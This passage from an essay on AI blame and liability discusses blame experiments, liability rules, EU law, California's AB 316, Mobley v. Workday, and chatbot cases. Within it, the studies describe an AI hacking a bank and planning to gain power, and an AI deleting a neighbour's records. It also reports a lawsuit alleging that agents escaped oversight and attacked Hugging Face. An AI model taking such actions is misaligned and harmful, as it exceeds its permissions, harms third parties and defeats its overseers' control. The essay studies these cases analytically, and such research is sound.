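The result reversed in the second study when Brown told the AI to break into the accounts. Participants rated Brown 82.0 for causality and the AI 62.2, and the gap in blame was wider, at 86.8 against 47.5, even though the AI still did all the hacking. Carro and Lagnado report that when both roles belong to people, participants generally treat the one who carries out the act as the main cause. They suggest that participants saw the AI as less free than a person to depart from its instructions. But the AI's ratings hardly changed when it had still more freedom than in the basic story, forming its own plan to gain power and hacking the bank to pay for it.

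The third study swapped the roles. The AI told Brown to generate money, and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants gave him a blame rating of 93.9, while an AI that made the same decision had received 73.8.

### Adding the developer

The fourth study, with 159 participants, added the AI's developer. Some read that Brown had asked for the crime, and that the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors even though its tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks. The others read that Brown had made the innocent request and gone shopping while the AI worked, and that the developer had not done enough security testing. The table compares their average blame ratings with those from the second study, which did not mention a developer.

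| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent request, no developer | 49.7 | 73.8 | – |
| Innocent request, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Criminal request, no developer | 86.8 | 47.5 | – |
| Criminal request, developer ignored its tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |

People gave the developer high blame ratings in both stories, although it was further from the loss than the AI. After the innocent request, they also rated its causality at 81.8, compared with 73.3 for the AI and 38.1 for Brown. Adding the developer to the story lowered Brown's blame rating by about 13 points and his causality rating by a similar amount. The changes in the AI's ratings were small enough to be due to chance. When Brown had asked for the crime, adding the developer did not reduce his blame.

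The fall in Brown's blame is weaker evidence than it looks. It only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and the analysis did not show that his ratings fell by more than the AI's. The fourth study also left out a detail from the second that may have made Brown look worse, which was that he wanted the money for a political campaign. The first study had left this out too, and compared with that study his blame fell by only about 9 points and his causality rating by 4. But the fourth study also had him leave the AI unsupervised, a new lapse that should have raised his blame.

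Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party. When Brown asked for the crime, they put the likelihood of the loss without him at an average of about 24 out of 100 if the story left out the developer and 59 if it included the developer, but they blamed him just as much in both versions. People may therefore reject the vendor's and the clinic's excuse that correcting one lapse alone would not have saved the patient, though they may be more forgiving of carelessness than of bank robbery.

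The developer that had tested too little got about as much blame as the one that had ignored its results, even though participants thought the first developer was less able to foresee the loss (61.7 against 80.8). The comparison is imperfect because Brown's request also differed between the two stories. The developer in the dosage case documented its finding, but none of these stories included a developer that had warned its customers, or an API vendor that might have passed the warning on.

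### Splitting the AI in two

The fifth study removed the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that worked out the steps and a tool that carried them out. After the innocent request, the tool scored 79.3 for blame, the language model 69.9 and Brown 28.2. Brown's score was about 21 points lower than in the second study and 17 points lower than in the first, which had no political campaign. After the criminal request, splitting the AI made no significant difference to how much blame he received.

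Carro and Lagnado also report that the AI's causality rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7 when they split the AI into a language model and a tool. The 68.7 is for the language model alone. The tool scored 78.4, so the rating for the AI as a whole may have fallen very little.

Brown did the same thing whether the story described one AI or two parts of one. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants held him less responsible in the two-part version because they spread responsibility over all the parts they read about, although nobody had asked them to divide a fixed amount.

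### Whether people assume a fixed total

People seem to treat the total amount of blame as partly fixed at most. After the innocent request, adding the developer raised the combined blame from about 124 points to 187. The developer received 82 points, while Brown and the AI together lost about 19. If participants had been dividing a fixed total, Brown and the AI would have lost all 82.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found a clearer trade-off between blaming a person and blaming a machine. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the person or the machine. In the third study, more blame for one went with less for the other. Dyer, Pizarro and Ariely (2022), in *They Had It Coming*, found the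 same trade-off for crimes. People who thought the victim had helped cause the crime blamed the perpetrator less.

A new fact can increase blame for two parties at once. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed both an AI's developers and its users more after learning that the AI had given a plainly discriminatory reason for a decision, such as someone's race.

Another possibility is that people excuse a party that seems innocent when someone else is at fault, but don't do the same for a party that seems guilty. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) found that the more a negligent person had contributed to a harm, the less participants blamed an innocent one, but the innocent person's contribution did not reduce the blame on the negligent one. This would explain why the developer's presence seemed to reduce the blame on Brown only when his request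 was innocent.

Participants may also have had a good reason to blame Brown less, which could explain the drop in blame without the pie fallacy. They read that expert testing could have anticipated the failure, which suggests that an ordinary user could not have. Brown's foreseeability rating fell from 42.4 to 25.1.

### What the ratings say about desert

If people do treat blame as partly fixed, they could be wrong. Philosophers cannot ignore their judgments altogether, because arguments about assassins and bombs also rely on what seems right in a particular case. But a judgment is weaker evidence if it changes with something irrelevant. Brown did the same thing whether the story described the AI as one system or two, so it is hard to see how he could deserve 50 points of blame in one version and 28 in the other.

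An average can also hide a lot of disagreement. Brown's blame ratings averaged 28.2 with a standard deviation of 33, so some participants must have blamed him far more than others did. And the scale does not distinguish between different meanings of blame, so a participant who gives a party 80 may mean that it deserves resentment, that it should pay, or that someone should stop it from doing the same again.

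### Mock jurors and companies

Juries often have to divide fault into percentages, whether or not they think blame has a fixed total. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues had 199 Americans act as jurors. Each read two of four stories and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company behind the AI, and the AI itself. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share. The neighbour had twice ignored advice to back up the records.

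About 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had given identical answers about a novel that leaked through an AI, but they reassigned the AI's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
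| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. The second kept the other shares in the same proportion to one another. The third assigned the company less fault than before, even though its product had leaked the novel.

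Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. This happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. In 26 answers, the victim or the user got more blame than a proportional split would have given them. Leakage is not always a mistake, because in two of the stories the evidence did not connect the company's product to the harm. But if the AI was at fault because the company built it badly, it is hard to see why the victim's share should grow.

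Participants were more consistent in ranking parties by fault than in assigning each a share. They generally gave more fault to parties that they thought had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so with reasonable effort. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one that met more of these conditions got at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties met the same conditions, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. A jury's view that the vendor was more at fault than the clinic may therefore be more reliable than its view that the vendor was 60% at fault.

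In the last part of the experiment, some participants learned of a legal rule with a fault threshold, under which a small change in fault could make a large difference to what the victim received. They moved fault across the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of such a rule. Those who crossed it never mentioned the money. One reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's compensation, and repeated their earlier explanation.

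The experiment cannot show whether people naturally assume a fixed total of blame, because its percentages had to add up to 100. It also used one company that both developed and deployed the AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also asked people to rank "developer or deployer" as one party. Neither design can show how people would divide blame among the developer, the vendor and the clinic.

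### Firms that point elsewhere

If people blame a firm less when they blame someone else more, the firm can benefit from shifting blame. In a lawsuit over its denials of medical care, the American insurer UnitedHealth has said that an AI tool served only as a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, report that the plaintiffs accuse the company of knowing the tool was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing, and the case is still open.

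People may readily accept that a human made the decision. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, 1,801 participants in four studies read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loans unfairly. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, if the other member was an AI than if it was a person, even when asked to imagine being the human member themselves. If a clinic has a nurse check its chatbot, patients could blame the nurse for an error that began with the model.

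Minjoo Joo gave people stories about harm done by AI, such as racist labelling of photographs, and sometimes gave the AI a name, an age and a hobby. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who thought the AI had a more humanlike mind blamed it more, and tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame. A company that gives its chatbot a personality to please customers might therefore also escape some blame when the chatbot does harm.

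Blaming a company might benefit its employees in a similar way. PsyPost's *Can companies, political groups or organizations have a single mind?* describes an experiment by Adam Waytz and Liane Young in which people who saw more of a mind in a group, such as a corporation, saw less of one in its members. This gives some support to the worry that blaming companies helps their employees avoid blame, though the experiment measured beliefs about minds rather than blame.

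In the dosage case, the clinic would probably gain the most by pointing to the other parties' fault, since nobody had told it about the wrong doses. The vendor would gain less if jurors knew it had the developer's report, because others' fault seems to do little to reduce the blame on a party that already looks guilty. The vendor might reduce its blame more by describing the service as many separate parts, or by asking why the patient did not check the dose with a pharmacist, though neither tactic would change what it knew or did.

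## How the law divides liability along the chain

An injured patient may need money for treatment before anyone agrees on who is to blame, and a court that hears the claim has to decide who pays and how much. Judges and legislators have therefore had to settle in practice some of the questions that divide philosophers. Their rules concern liability, but most resemble some moral view of how several parties share responsibility.

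### One claim against three firms

Suppose the patient in the dosage case sues all three firms for a loss of $700,000. The court assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the vendor and 30% to the clinic.

Barker and Steele's *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* (2015) compares two rules for such a case. Under joint and several liability, any defendant responsible for a single, indivisible injury may have to pay for all of it. The patient could collect the whole $700,000 from the vendor, which would then have to seek contribution (payment towards their shares) from the other firms. Under proportionate liability, each firm owes the patient only its own share.

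If all three firms can pay, they end up paying the same amounts under either rule. If one is bankrupt, say the clinic, the outcomes differ. Under joint and several liability, the vendor and the developer have to cover the clinic's share. If they split it in the ratio of their own faults (5 to 2), the vendor pays $500,000 in total and the developer $200,000. Under proportionate liability, the patient does not receive the clinic's $210,000 share.

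Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed while acting for it. Usually, an employer pays for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, so the patient can sue the vendor without finding the person who chose the filter's default setting. A customer is not normally liable in this way for its supplier's mistakes. But if a court decided that the vendor had been acting for the clinic, the patient could collect both firms' shares from the clinic. The clinic could then try to recover $350,000 from the vendor.

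| Rule and circumstances | Developer pays | Vendor pays | Clinic pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, all firms solvent | $140,000 | $350,000 | $210,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, clinic bankrupt | $200,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportionate, clinic bankrupt | $140,000 | $350,000 | $0 | $210,000 |
| Proportionate, clinic also answers for the vendor | $140,000 | $0 | $560,000 | $0 |

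Joint and several liability fits the view that several parties can each be fully responsible for one harm. The patient still cannot collect more than the loss, and contribution divides that fixed total among the liable parties. Proportionate liability is closer to judging each firm by its own part. Vicarious liability resembles Feinberg's liability without fault when the employer was careful. It also fits theories of group agency, in which a firm acts through its staff.

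The main argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the bankrupt clinic's share, and a careless firm has less claim to be spared than an innocent patient. The main argument against it is that a rich developer with a fifth of the fault could end up paying for everything. Critics of proportionate liability, the newer rule, also object that it conflicts with corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers should repair the losses they wrongfully cause. Barker and Steele do not think this objection is decisive. They argue that if the rule rests on a different ethical basis, one has to judge that basis on its merits.

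### Paying for part of a loss

Corrective justice may not even favour the older rule. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) starts from corrective justice and concludes that defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. The argument is roughly that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, exists to make people repair what their wrongdoing caused, so those whose wrongdoing was only part of the cause should not have to repair the whole loss.

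For example, suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm, and that in the circumstances the drunkenness gave a crash a probability of 0.9 and the rain gave it 0.2. Dividing each probability by their sum gives contributions of 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 for the drunkenness and 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18 for the rain, the values in *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017). The driver would owe about 82% of the loss, and the victim would bear the other 18% because no one is liable for the rain.

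That seems generous to the driver, who could have stayed at home. A defender of the principle can reply that someone harmed by rain alone would have no claim against anyone, so the rain's part of this loss is ordinary bad luck. This reply is consistent, but the innocent victim still bears part of the loss even though the driver, who was at fault, could pay for it.

Whether the principle leads to proportionate liability in the dosage case depends on how a court treats the model's flaw. If the court treats it as background, the vendor and the clinic are each fully responsible on Kaiserman's account, and each would owe the whole $700,000, much as under joint and several liability. If the court counts it as a cause too, each lapse was only part of a cause, and each firm owes only part of the loss.

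A firm's contribution also does not depend on its motives. A vendor that hid the developer's report would owe no more than one that misplaced it, if their silence contributed equally to the harm. Ignoring motives would be a serious defect in a theory of blame, but it is easier to accept in a theory of who should repair a loss.

### European rules for products and AI systems

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, so the old ones still cover a chatbot launched earlier.

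Liability under the directive is strict, so a patient has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider factors including the product's labelling and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it.

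Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product. DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that Recital 13, part of the directive's preamble, treats a developer of software, including AI systems, as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component and the maker of the finished product are both liable, and firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

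In the dosage case, the chatbot would be the product and the model one of its components. The patient could argue that people are entitled to expect a medical chatbot not to give them wrong doses with nobody checking. If that argument succeeded, the patient could claim the whole loss from the developer or from the chatbot's manufacturer, probably the clinic that built it. The vendor's position is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether a working filter is defective if the vendor supplies it switched off.

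A firm that substantially alters a product outside the maker's control and puts it back on the market becomes liable for it, unless the damage came from a part the change did not affect. If the clinic had fine-tuned the model on its own records, the developer might argue that the clinic was liable instead. The patient could reply that the developer's tests had found the dosing fault before the fine-tuning.

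The directive also lets a small or very small software firm and the maker of the finished product agree that the maker will not claim money back from the firm. This protects a start-up from a ruinous bill without reducing what the patient can claim.

This is close to Goetze's view that people who build AI systems should take on some of a wrongdoer's duties even when they are blameless. A developer that had tested its model carefully and found nothing wrong might still have to pay. But paying would not involve the apology or explanation that Goetze also wants.

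The EU's AI Act deals with duties before a harm, not with damages after it. Under Article 25, as adopted in 2024, a firm takes on the duties of a "provider", the Act's word for a developer, in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

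The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

If the clinic's chatbot counted as high-risk, the clinic could become its provider by using a general-purpose model for medicine. The developer might then have to tell the clinic about the wrong doses. This resembles the duty to pass on test findings that Held's account supports, but a developer could use an exception to avoid it. A clause forbidding medical use would limit what the developer owed the clinic, even if the developer knew that clinics ignored the clause. Morally, knowing this would make it worse for the developer to stay silent about the wrong doses.

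### Blaming the machine in court

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. The legislature passed it as AB 316, and the governor signed it in October 2025. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presented the law as a way to keep people accountable as the technology develops.

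The excuse that a model acted autonomously is a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. The section bars that excuse but still lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A developer can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, which was Matthias's main point, and the three firms in the dosage case can still blame one another.

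Reed and colleagues point out that people's liability when their agents or machines go wrong depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions they took, so it is not automatic. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's suggestion that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that it is enough that a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if not exactly how it would happen. On their view, an AI agent's well-known unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse anyone who deploys the agent.

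Blycha and colleagues have the better argument in the dosage case, because the developer's tests had already found that kind of error. Their argument is weaker when a system causes a kind of harm nobody has seen before, since almost any harm is foreseeable if described loosely enough.

US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that was not law as of 4 December, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

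### Mobley v. Workday

An American court has been considering whether a software vendor can be held liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use the software and was rejected every time. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

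Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal laws cover employers. Judge Rita Lin let the main federal claims proceed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading applications in an office when the employer delegates the same function to either.

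At the hearing, Judge Lin described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers who use it. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, because they would not know about it. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that the law makes agents liable in order to close this gap.

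In Lin's example, as in the dosage case where the vendor stayed silent, one firm has the knowledge and another makes the decision that affects the public, so nobody is at fault under a rule that considers only the second firm. Lin held that Workday could be liable for its own conduct while acting for the employers. This differs from vicarious liability, which would make the employers pay for Workday's conduct.

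A later ruling separated the vendor's liability further from its customers'. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, of the law firm Duane Morris, report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. They say the court rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable if the employer was not, and held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. Kaiserman similarly objected to making an accomplice's guilt depend on somebody else's.

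No court has found that Workday discriminated. On 10 November 2026, the company asked Judge Lin not to let applicants sue as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said that each customer turns on and configures its AI features. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of them.

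Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections or silence both from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a causal argument that the outcome would have been the same without the AI. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Answering for a chatbot's words

A firm may also try to pass responsibility to its users. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier, a security expert, wrote that the ruling could be devastating for the product if it held.

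In an earlier Canadian case, Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The airline lost and was held responsible for the chatbot, as it would be for its website.

Both decisions count against the clinic. It could not avoid liability by blaming the chatbot, and a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would probably not protect it much, because a patient is no more able to check a dose than a Google user is to check a search summary, and has more to lose if the answer is wrong.

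Schneier would go further and have the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that is liable for its human writers' mistakes would also be liable for its AI's mistakes, so it could not cut its liability costs by replacing the writers with AI. This is sensible when the deployer built the system, as Google did, but less fair to a clinic whose supplier withheld a safety report.

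Reed and colleagues argue that putting all the duties on one party makes that party answer for things it neither knew about nor controlled. They would keep the regulated user of an AI system primarily responsible, but also hold firms further up the chain responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is close to the moral accounts that judge each firm by its own part.

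### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over how it tests AI models during development. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation.

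No court has ruled on these allegations. According to the state, OpenAI says it did not learn of its loss of control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment on the lawsuit when the news site CyberScoop published *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

The Attorney General rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. This argument goes further than AB 316 requires, since the section only removes a defence. The state is trying to show fault in decisions that people at OpenAI made before the attack, much as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks trace blame to those who enable an artificial agent to act. If the state succeeds, the result will be closer to a finding of blame than strict liability is.

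The case will not show how to divide a loss among several firms, because OpenAI is the only company the state has sued. California also wants court orders and civil penalties. An order to improve testing would serve Young's forward-looking purpose, while a penalty would express condemnation even if no victim received any of the money.

### Debts that move and blame that does not

A firm can owe money without having done anything wrong, as a careful manufacturer may under the European directive. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for everyone who deploys an AI agent as an open question. They warn that strict liability could deter firms from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. That is a good reason to consider insurance when designing a liability rule, but the price of a policy doesn't affect whether a firm deserves blame. Even if an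 insurer pays the vendor's $350,000, the vendor is still the one to blame for withholding the developer's report.

Contracts can also move the cost. Suppose the vendor's standard terms include an indemnity requiring the clinic to cover any claim against the vendor. The clinic would then pay $560,000 and the vendor nothing, as in the last row of the table. The European directive forbids contract terms that limit what a firm owes the injured person, but firms can generally still agree among themselves who bears the cost. Teubner's proposal to make a network pay together would likewise settle the debt without showing that the network was at fault.

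An indemnity could also be relevant to blame. A vendor that knew the clinic would pay for its mistakes had less reason to read the developer's report or ask who was checking the answers. If the vendor took less care as a result, the indemnity would help explain why it was at fault.
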